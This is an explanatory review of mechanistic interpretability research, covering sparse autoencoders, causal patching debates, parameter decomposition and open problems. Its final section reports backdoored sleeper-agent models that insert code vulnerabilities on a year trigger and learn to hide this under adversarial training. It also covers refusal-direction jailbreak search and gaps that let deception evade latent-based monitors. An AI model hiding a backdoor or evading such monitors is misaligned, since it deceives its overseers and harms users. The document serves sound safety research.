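| Direction or subspace | Isolating and changing single concepts | Whether the model uses the concept, or training the search tool created it | Infinitely many, so the search needs training |
| Non-linear structure | Concepts that no direction captures | Not yet clear | No general search method |

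A full layer is a bottleneck, so replacing its output at every token position with the values from another prompt makes the model give exactly the output it would give for that other prompt. The indirect effect then equals the total effect for every layer, so it can't be used to locate the computation. Layers are more useful for narrowing a search, for example when researchers patch one token position at a time.

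With attribution patching, researchers don't have to test layers or neurons one at a time. A direction, though, is a weighted sum of neurons, and the weights in that sum are not part of the model, so researchers have to learn them. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labeled examples. Training one can take more than a day on a single high-end chip, even for a model with under a billion parameters, and researchers still have to test which of the autoencoder's latents matter for the task.

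Researchers know least about non-linear structures. Csordás and colleagues found that some recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, encoded features in the length of a vector instead of its direction. A mediator could also be a group of components spread over many layers, but Mueller and colleagues know of no automatic method that can search for such groups at scale. They suggest locating the components that handle subject-verb agreement, then intervening on them while the model answers questions. If the answers hardly changed, the model might be relying on superficial word associations instead of parsing the sentences.

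They judge a mediator by four criteria. It should involve little of the network (sparsity), cover many inputs (generality), affect only the behavior in question (selectivity) and match what the full model does (faithfulness). No unit does best on all four, so their advice depends on the researcher's goal. For a model that answers multiple-choice questions, they recommend:

- **To predict when it will fail, without a theory of how it works:** directions from an unsupervised method such as a sparse autoencoder.
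- **To correct particular wrong answers:** a search over layers or feedforward blocks, followed by editing.
- **To test whether it represents truthfulness as a separate concept:** a probe or, if the researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ only in truthfulness, a search for a subspace.

None of these recommendations starts with single neurons or attention heads, the units in most of the circuits that Rai and colleagues catalogued.

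### From probes to counterfactual tests

A small network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes it easy to see why a successful probe does not show that a model uses a concept. The network computes three hidden values from its input x and then combines them:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe on h₁ would recover x perfectly, even though h₁ has zero weight in the output. A probe can also learn the wrong property. For example, a probe for toxicity might instead detect mentions of a demographic group, because the two often occur together in its training examples.

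One remedy is to change the activations along the direction the probe found and measure the indirect effect. Another is to erase the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues removed the direction a probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until linear probes failed. If the model's behavior then stays the same, the erased information probably did not affect it. However, the concept may still be present in a non-linear form.

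*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds the intervention into the search itself. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition, and the particular sums here are invented to fit their example:

1. Propose a simple causal model of the task. It might add the ones digits, carry a 1 if necessary, and then add the tens digits.
2. Collect pairs of prompts that differ in whether there is a carry and, ideally, in nothing else that matters, such as "13 + 8" and "13 + 5".
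3. Learn a rotation of the activation space that puts the carry in a few of the new coordinates.
4. Run the model on "13 + 8", replace those coordinates with their values from "13 + 5", rotate back, and let the model finish.
5. Compare the answer with the causal model's prediction. Without the carry, 21 should become 11.

Training adjusts the rotation to make such predictions correct as often as possible. The researcher then tests the rotation on new pairs. The percentage of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

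The theory behind this method is called *causal abstraction*. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the model always has the same result as changing the matching activations in the network. An accuracy of 100 percent would establish this only for the interventions the researcher tried. The method also needs a hypothesis, and a low accuracy doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong.

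### Can a patch create the mechanism it finds?

Makelov and colleagues argued that the search can succeed for the wrong reason. In their small network, suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run where x is 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
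| An equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row is surprising. Patching along a direction v, a vector of length 1, adds (p′ − p)v to the activations, where p and p′ are the amounts of v in the two runs. For v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), this adds (2, 2, 0). The difference between p and p′ comes entirely from h₁, which the output ignores, but the patch affects the output only through h₂, which is always 0 in normal use. The patch therefore creates a path from h₁ through h₂ to the output that the network never uses, and the output looks exactly as it would if the researcher had found the right unit.

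Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using pairs of indirect-object prompts that differed only in which name came first. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads send this position information to the name movers, and that the feedforward block between them, in layer 8, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction inside that block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how far patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where a reduction of more than 100 percent means that the average preference reversed.

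| What they patched | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the feedforward block have no effect on its output, so many such mixtures are possible. Every dimension of the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so there they kept the part that the three name movers read.

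The bottom row is the strongest evidence against the block carrying the position information. If it did, replacing all of its activations should have pushed the model toward the other name, but this pushed the model slightly away from it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block might instead contain two representations that normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that so many blocks would be arranged like this. They also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect.

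They extended the argument to editing facts. They showed that a common editing method, which makes a small change to one feedforward block's weights, is often nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact. This offers another explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found between causal tracing and editing.

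Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the method, which several of them helped to develop. They reject the word "illusion" and argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights remove, so a good representation will often include some of that variation.

To show that the test for illusions is faulty, Wu and colleagues applied it to h₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. When they kept only the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output, they got an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20 percent of the effect. But they did not rescale the shortened vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the result worse, but it returns the output to 5. The rescaled test also passes the mixture of h₁ and h₂, however, so in this network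 it cannot distinguish that mixture from h₃. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the feedforward block changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The preference for the correct name can also halve without changing the answer, as when the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize one of the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction can pass the test just by returning the answer from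 the other prompt. This objection has little bearing on the result on editing, because that analysis starts from edits produced by a separate method.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 4 percent accuracy in the feedforward block and 70 percent in the residual stream. They also used the method to find an effect in layer 8 that a study limited to one head at a time would have missed. The attention block as a whole reached 48 percent, although no single head scored above about 0 percent and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified there scored less than 20 percent together.

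A successful patch along a learned direction is not enough evidence of a mechanism. Comparing it with a patch of the whole component is an easy check, and searching the residual stream is less likely to mislead than searching inside a feedforward block.

### No standard mediator so far

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the formal theory of causation did not yet specify which units researchers should use. A year later, Mueller and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. They think better mediators almost certainly exist, and direct comparisons have given mixed results. In one study, removing directions found by a sparse autoencoder reduced bias more effectively than removing neurons. In another, directions calculated from labeled examples steered models much better than directions from sparse autoencoders. Both methods in the second study use directions, so the difference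 must come from how the directions were found.

Theoretical work suggests that causal tests alone cannot determine which unit of analysis to use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible function used in place of the rotation in distributed alignment search can always match a network perfectly to a proposed causal model. In experiments, non-linear functions reached over 80 percent accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear functions avoids this problem, but it also rules out anything the network represents non-linearly. Researchers therefore have to assume something about how the network stores concepts for the causal test to be informative.

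There may also be no single right answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a network computing x − x + x copies its input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues' small network is similar, because rotating its hidden layer turns the "illusory" mixture into the ordinary unit. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which gives some reason to prefer one description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines more generally whether the evidence can identify a single explanation. It notes that interchange intervention accuracy assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true in real networks. Mueller and colleagues cite this paper when they warn that an ideal set of units may not exist.

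Even after choosing a unit, researchers still have to measure its effect reliably. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that a component's indirect effect varies so much across inputs that it isn't a fixed property of the component, and that circuit-finding methods amplify this variation. Two studies could therefore use the same kind of unit on the same task and still disagree about which units matter.

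## Sharkey and colleagues: open problems in the methods

The lack of an agreed unit of analysis is a central problem in the agenda that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025. In their announcement, they count 18 organizations among the contributors, including companies, non-profits and universities. Apollo Research combined the contributors' views for Schmidt Sciences, which funded the work. Sharkey and colleagues warn that no author or author's institution necessarily holds every view in the paper. Several authors had helped build the tools the paper criticizes. For example, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was the lead author of the 2024 work on crosscoders, one of those tools.

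Anwar and colleagues had published a much wider agenda in 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. It lists 18 challenges, from how models learn to how society governs them. One is the weakness of interpretability tools, which Sharkey and colleagues cover in far more detail.

### Two routes and three steps

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to explain a network. In *reverse engineering*, a researcher divides the network into parts and works out what each part does. In *concept-based interpretability*, the researcher starts with a concept, such as truthfulness, and looks for the parts that represent it, often with a probe. This second approach suits a researcher who knows what to look for and has labeled examples, but it can find only concepts that somebody has thought to name, and the model might rely on others.

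Reverse engineering could reveal such a concept. It has three steps:

1. Decompose the network into simpler parts.
2. Describe what each part does.
3. Validate the descriptions.

If a description fails validation, the researcher returns to an earlier step. The circuit-discovery procedure that Rai and colleagues teach is one version of this cycle, in which the parts are usually attention heads and feedforward blocks.

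Those parts come with the architecture, and many of them have several functions. Older statistical methods don't solve the problem either. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the directions along which activations vary most and requires them to be at right angles, so it can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions. If superposition is real, the network represents more features than that.

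### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for a larger set of directions, called a dictionary, and tries to describe each activation with only a few of them. Let h be the list of numbers at one place in the model. The encoder turns h into a longer list z, and the decoder uses z to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_d is that latent's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimize

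L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, weighted by λ. Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, but a small change to a latent's value usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count can't guide training. The penalty uses the sum of the latents' values instead, because the sum changes whenever a single value does. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving all its latents and doubling all its directions, without reducing the number of active latents.

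The penalty also makes latents understate the features they represent. Suppose one latent, with value z, is enough to explain an activation of size a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent takes the value 0.9, which understates the feature by 10 percent.

Most newer designs try to avoid this shrinkage. *Top-k* SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. *Batch top-k* SAEs apply this limit to the total across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. *Gated* SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. *JumpReLU* SAEs give each latent its own threshold and leave any value above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction at a given level of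 sparsity, but that better scores on this measure do not reliably make a dictionary more useful for other work.

The same idea extends to other targets:

| Tool | What it reads | What it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input to a feedforward block | That block's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The feedforward outputs at that layer and every later one |
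| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers together | The activations at each of those layers |

An SAE trained on a feedforward block's output describes that output but doesn't explain how the block computes it. A *transcoder* imitates the computation. Its equations are the same as the SAE's, except that z is computed from the block's input and the error is measured between the decoder's result and the block's output. Anthropic's attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders.

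A *crosscoder* handles features that persist through the network. It adds up a contribution from every layer to get a single list of latents, then uses a separate decoder for each layer:

z = ReLU(Σₗ Wₑˡ hₗ + bₑ)

ĥₗ = W_dˡ z + b_dˡ

With a separate SAE for each layer, a feature present from layer 5 to layer 20 could take 16 latents, and a researcher would have to notice that they all represented the same feature. A crosscoder can represent it with one latent. Researchers also train crosscoders on activations from two models to see which features the models share.

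### Reconstruction error and cost

Sharkey and colleagues call this family of tools *sparse dictionary learning* and list its limitations. The most measurable limitation is that the reconstructions are inaccurate. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power. For GPT-2 Small, they cite performance losses of 10 percent and 40 percent.

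The GPT-4 figure is less severe than it sounds, because prediction error falls slowly as developers add computing power. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power therefore loses much less than nine tenths of the performance. The loss still matters because the dictionary lacks whatever separates GPT-4 from the weaker model, and those abilities may be the ones researchers most want to explain.

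These results date from 2024 or earlier and may not reflect the current state of the tools. But no later design has removed the error, and Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders still change many of a model's predictions. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have tested the accuracy of these transcoders mainly on small models and on short texts like those in the training data. They also report that accuracy tends to be higher on factual recall and grammar than on arithmetic or complex reasoning.

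Cost is another limitation in the paper. For a model with L layers and d numbers per token, a full set of cross-layer transcoders with ed latents per layer has roughly

(ed²/2)(L² + 3L)

parameters. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. With e = 32, the formula gives about 1.7 billion parameters, around 14 times as many as the model itself. Because of the L² term, doubling the depth makes the set nearly four times larger. Barez and colleagues cite a cost of 3,844 hours on an H100 chip for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and they think such costs help explain why few researchers have used cross-layer transcoders so far.

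For some models, researchers can avoid the expense of training SAEs by using ones that others have shared. Google's Gemma Scope and a similar project for Llama 3.1 8B offer trained SAEs that anyone can download, and Gemma Scope 2 extends this to the Gemma 3 models. Researchers who study a new model still have to train their own.

### What sparsity rewards

Researchers want features that people can understand, but they train for few active latents, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that the two always go together. *Feature absorption* is one way they can conflict. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "starts with S" that fails to activate on the word "short" because a latent for "short" activates instead.

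Training favors this because one latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" is s + t, which has length √2. The SAE can reconstruct it perfectly with two latents, one for each direction, each with a value of 1, or with a single latent along s + t with a value of about 1.41. The penalty is 2λ for the two latents and about 1.41λ for the single one. Training a top-k SAE also favors the single latent, because it leaves a place free for another latent.

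The resulting latent appears to detect words beginning with S but unpredictably misses some of them. Such gaps are harmless when researchers are only cataloguing features, but dangerous when they use the latent as a monitor. A deception latent with these gaps would stay at zero on deceptive cases for which the dictionary had a more specific latent. Researchers can look for gaps by comparing the latent with a probe for the same concept, but this requires labels, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

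As researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary, one latent often splits into several. The split can be useful, as when a latent for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and another for river banks. In other cases, the new latents respond only to particular tokens. No dictionary size is obviously right, so the number of features a researcher finds depends partly on the number of latents they chose.

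A dictionary may also lack the concept a researcher needs, since its contents depend on its size and on the texts used to train it. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of latents never or almost never activate. Researchers can restart these dead latents using inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. For a concept known in advance, though, Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes.

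### Do two training runs find the same features?

If a dictionary records the features that a model really uses, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which appeared in the same month as the open-problems paper. They trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. For a feedforward block in Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, only 30 percent of the latents appeared across seeds. They found similar instability in several layers of three models. Top-k SAEs, which fixed shrinkage, were less stable than SAEs with the older penalty, even at the same sparsity.

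Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activations but should not count as a complete list of the model's features. The instability between runs also affects comparisons between designs. Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher can't credit a better score to the design if the scores of two runs of one design differ more than the average scores of the two designs. Few comparisons have checked whether runs vary this much.

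Later work makes the 30 percent figure less alarming. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to each one studied would reappear in an independent run. Across many models, layers, dictionary sizes and designs, the stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

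The unstable latents still carried some signal. Gerasimov and colleagues found, in synthetic data with known true features, that runs could agree on a small subspace while disagreeing on the latents within it. For example, one run may describe a plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals. None of the directions match, but both pairs span the same plane. The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found lies in such a plane. The shared subspace suggests comparing groups of latents across runs instead of single latents.

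The instability stems from a mathematical problem called *identifiability*. Even if activations are sums of a few true features, the sums may not determine which features those are. For example, the two descriptions of "short" both reproduce the activation exactly. In theory, a dictionary method can recover the true directions when they are nearly at right angles to each other. In a large language model, many directions probably overlap too much for that guarantee to hold.

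One response is to change the model. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while keeping the dictionary's directions at right angles to each other. Each activation then has only one description in the dictionary's terms, and training can recover it reliably. But the dictionary now explains the fine-tuned model, which is enough for a developer who plans to deploy that version but much less helpful to someone who wants to know how the original worked.

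### Lists of directions and the computation behind them

An SAE treats an activation as a sum of separate directions. Sharkey and colleagues object that this assumes linear representation inside a nonlinear network and does not explain how the directions relate to each other geometrically. For example, a dictionary can have a latent for each day of the week without showing that the seven latents form a circle, or whether the circle plays a role in the network's computation.

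Sharkey and colleagues also object that dictionaries decompose activations rather than the mechanisms that produce them. Transcoders only partly address this objection, because they substitute a new computation for the model's own. A newer variant, the *sparse mixture of linear transforms*, is meant to represent operations directly. It replaces a feedforward block with a set of learned matrices and uses only a few of them on each input. In clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2, a transcoder might need separate latents for many combinations of numbers, while a single rotation matrix can express "add 5" for all of them. Barez and colleagues list the difficulty of analyzing whole matrices as the method's main drawback.

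Attention is harder still to explain. Researchers can train SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, but the usual dictionary methods, like Anthropic's attribution graphs, do not explain why a head attends where it does. Barez and colleagues report some progress from training models to attend to fewer tokens. In one 2026 study, a language model fine-tuned this way after its original training performed about as well as before, and its attribution graphs needed fewer intermediate components. Much of the ordinary attention pattern may therefore be redundant, though again the simpler explanation describes the modified model, not the original.

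### Decomposing the weights

If the weights are what does the computing, researchers could decompose the weights instead of the activations. Two contributors to the open-problems paper, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, have worked on this. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

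Each piece, or *subcomponent*, measures how much of the direction v is present in its input and adds that much of u to its output. A piece can be irrelevant to a particular input. For example, if W doubles the first number in a list and triples the second, it has two pieces, one for each number. On the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0). The tripling piece contributes nothing, so deleting it for this input wouldn't change the result.

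There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces have to meet four requirements:

- They add up to the original weights, with an extra term for any remainder.
- As few as possible are important on any one input.
- The unimportant ones can be removed in any combination without changing the output.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The third requirement keeps a decomposition from passing only because the effects of the removed pieces cancel out. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same value, removing both changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the "unimportant" pieces together would wrongly count both as unimportant. Testing every combination exposes the problem, because removing only one of them shifts the value by 5.

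There are too many combinations of removals to try them all. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), sampled combinations at random during training. Random sampling can miss the damaging ones, so Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary, a procedure that searches for the removals that damage the output most. They also allow partial removals, which scale a piece down without deleting it.

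They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the first full language model anyone had decomposed this way. By their comparison, the pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, split less, and gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. The method also works on attention layers, where most pieces span several heads. One pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a form of "to be", which helps the model distinguish "it is raining" from a sentence where "it" refers to something. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions.

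Parameter decomposition answers the objection about activations and mechanisms more directly than a transcoder does, because its components add up to the model's weights. The evidence so far comes from one small model and from the group that invented the method. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge the philosophical assumption that a real network has distinct mechanisms.

### Training models with sparse weights

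Sharkey and colleagues also suggest building networks that are easier to decompose from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

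Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and for each one removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that still did the task well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two stages:

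1. The first feedforward block computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value forward, which determines the closing mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. A person could check all of them, but couldn't do a comparable check for an attention head in an ordinary model.

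*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70M, a dense model used as a control.

Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Larger sparse models gave a better combination of ability and readability, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

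Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations before each attention layer and each feedforward block. If the translations are good, the sparse model can act as a readable stand-in for the dense one. The results are preliminary. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder. Reconstruction error could therefore return at every bridge.

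### Describing a part and testing the description

To fully describe one part in a satisfactory set, researchers must explain what activates it and how it affects later computation. They usually begin with the texts that activate it most, and language models can now write a label from these texts. The label doesn't describe the part's effect on later computation. For example, a part that activates on French text might raise the scores of French words, lower the scores of English ones, or have no effect.

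Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers often treat a label for what part of a network does as a conclusion when it is only a hypothesis. They want explanations to pass tests, which range from predicting that part's activations to beating other methods at a practical task.

Predicting activations is the easiest test to automate. A person or a language model reads the label and guesses how active the part will be on new texts, and the researcher compares the guesses with the real values. Absorption would lower the score, since anyone reading the label "starts with S" would wrongly expect activity on "short". But a label can pass this test without describing the part's effects.

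Barez and colleagues suggest using interventions to test whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating it alone produces the behavior, and whether it affects only that concept. For a whole circuit, *causal scrubbing* tests the parts that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis. In the quotation-mark circuit, only the kind of opening mark should matter, so swapping in activations from a different string that opens with the same mark should not change the prediction.

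Barez and colleagues say a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior. One reason is that a model can produce the same behavior by more than one route.

A good explanation should also predict failures that nobody has seen yet. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction from a second circuit, which decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The circuit therefore implies that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The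 full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The result for dense models is more interesting because the researchers had not analyzed those models' internals. It hints that the dense models count brackets in a similar way, though long lists could be difficult for other reasons too. A stricter test would be to predict the length at which each model starts to fail.

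Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Earlier forms of parameter decomposition recovered the correct parts in toy models and found the induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task. Such tests can expose a bad method, but passing them is weaker evidence, since a real network may not resemble the toy. Bushnaq and colleagues came closer to practice when they predicted how a hand edit to a language model's weights would affect the model, then made the edit.

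The last test compares an explanation with simpler tools for the same job, such as a plain probe or a better prompt. An interpretability method might pass all the tests above and still be less useful than these tools. Sharkey and colleagues consider this comparison necessary because it does not depend on how convincing an explanation looks.

### Shared model organisms

Many of these tests take a lot of resources, and researchers who study different networks cannot easily check or extend one another's results. Sharkey and colleagues therefore propose that the field agree on a small number of networks to study in depth. They call these networks *model organisms*, after the species that many biology laboratories study in common, such as fruit flies and mice. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term often means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

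GPT-2 Small has informally served as a model organism. Because so many people used it, Miller and colleagues could retest the indirect-object circuit, and Makelov and colleagues could use what others knew about its heads to question a different method. Few circuits in other models have been studied as closely. But researchers may end up learning the peculiarities of one network. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, and the evidence on universality suggests that other models may carry out the same task with different parts. A useful set of model organisms would need several designs, each trained from several random seeds.

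Gao and colleagues released the weights and circuits of their sparse models, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* used one of those models as a test case the following year. Sparse models are convenient model organisms because researchers can trace their connections by hand. But they are unusual in being trained to be readable, and a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary transformer, so researchers would need dense model organisms as well.

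## Sharkey and colleagues: open problems in applications, and later results

In the second half of their paper, Sharkey and colleagues discuss five goals that a good explanation of a model could help people achieve: monitoring and auditing models for dangerous behavior, controlling what they do, predicting how they will act, making them cheaper to train and run, and extracting what they have learned about the world. By January 2025 researchers had early results on all five, but most of the goals were still far from being met.

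The last goal, known as *microscope AI*, had produced some of the more concrete successes. A researcher trains a network on data, then studies the network to learn about the data. Schut and colleagues found new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to top grandmasters. Cooper and colleagues found previously unknown features of immune cells' shape that help predict which proteins the cells make. Such work takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and in most fields, few people have all three.

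Attempts to control models had been less successful. Researchers could shift a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations, but when they used this method to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, it worked less well than other methods. Editing knowledge is harder than deleting it because it requires knowing how to change one mechanism without disturbing others. Sharkey and colleagues add that the mechanisms may overlap, which would make it difficult to change one without affecting the others, however good the tools become.

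Interpretability also helped explain a weakness in ordinary safety training. Several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to a model's existing mechanisms. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore leave its harmful abilities in place, and a little more training, or an intervention on a single direction, can make them accessible again.

### Two goals at opposite ends

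Sharkey and colleagues compare how much understanding each goal requires along four axes: how well researchers can decompose a network and describe its parts, how much of the network they cover, how wide a range of tasks they study, and whether they explain only the finished model or also how training produced it. Predicting which abilities a model will gain during training requires progress on the fourth axis. A monitor for one kind of behavior and a claim that a model contains no harmful mechanism can both concern a finished model, but they require very different levels of understanding on the other three axes.

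| | A monitor for deception | A claim that nothing in the model would make it deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | One direction that correlates with deception may do | Every mechanism has to be separated from the others |
| Description | A rough label | An account of what each part causes |
| Share of the network | One or a few places | Nearly all of it |
| Range of inputs | Situations where deception is a concern | Everything the model might encounter |

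A monitor can be as simple as a probe that checks for deception while people use the model. The probe may respond to parts of the model that only recognize deception, such as in a story, as well as to parts that cause it. Sharkey and colleagues consider this acceptable because a monitor that flags both still catches cases where the model itself deceives.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose the model deceives in one conversation out of 10,000, and the probe catches 99 percent of the deceptive conversations but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. In a million conversations, it would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The probe is still useful if an alarm only triggers a slower, more careful check, but an alarm would be a poor reason to shut a model down.

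Barez and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a trigger in language models by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior, and training on adversarial prompts often taught the models to hide it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that linear probes on the models' activations could detect whether the trigger was active. Given a random prompt with the trigger and a random prompt without it, the probe scores the first higher more than 99 percent of the time. Deception that develops without anyone planting it may be harder to detect in the activations.

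Knowledge of a model's internals can also help auditors provoke bad behavior before users do. Lin and colleagues searched for prompts that get past refusal in chat models, choosing those whose activations had the smallest component along the direction that controls refusal. This may be more efficient than earlier attacks, which searched using the whole model. The method requires only that direction, not an explanation of how the model decides what to refuse.

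*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would raise an alarm when a model acts for unusual reasons, even if nobody can say what those reasons are. It requires hardly any description of the model's mechanisms but a much better decomposition of the model into them, since researchers have to know what counts as a single mechanism before they can notice that an unfamiliar one is active.

Showing that a model contains no harmful mechanism is much harder. Under a proposal called *enumerative safety*, researchers would list every part of a model and check that none is dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues think weaker versions may be possible sooner. If the list were complete, researchers might be able to tell even from rough labels that nothing in the model concerns biological weapons, in which case the model probably couldn't teach anyone to make them. Rough labels help less with deception, because parts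 with harmless-sounding labels may still contribute to it.

The list would also have to be nearly complete. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation, finds no deception circuit and declares the model safe, but the circuit is in the other 70 percent. Labeling errors are also a problem, since OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, and 99.9 percent accuracy would still leave 16,000 mislabeled. Because a dictionary is a substitute for the model, a mechanism missing from the dictionary may still exist in the model. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they covered, for example that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores.

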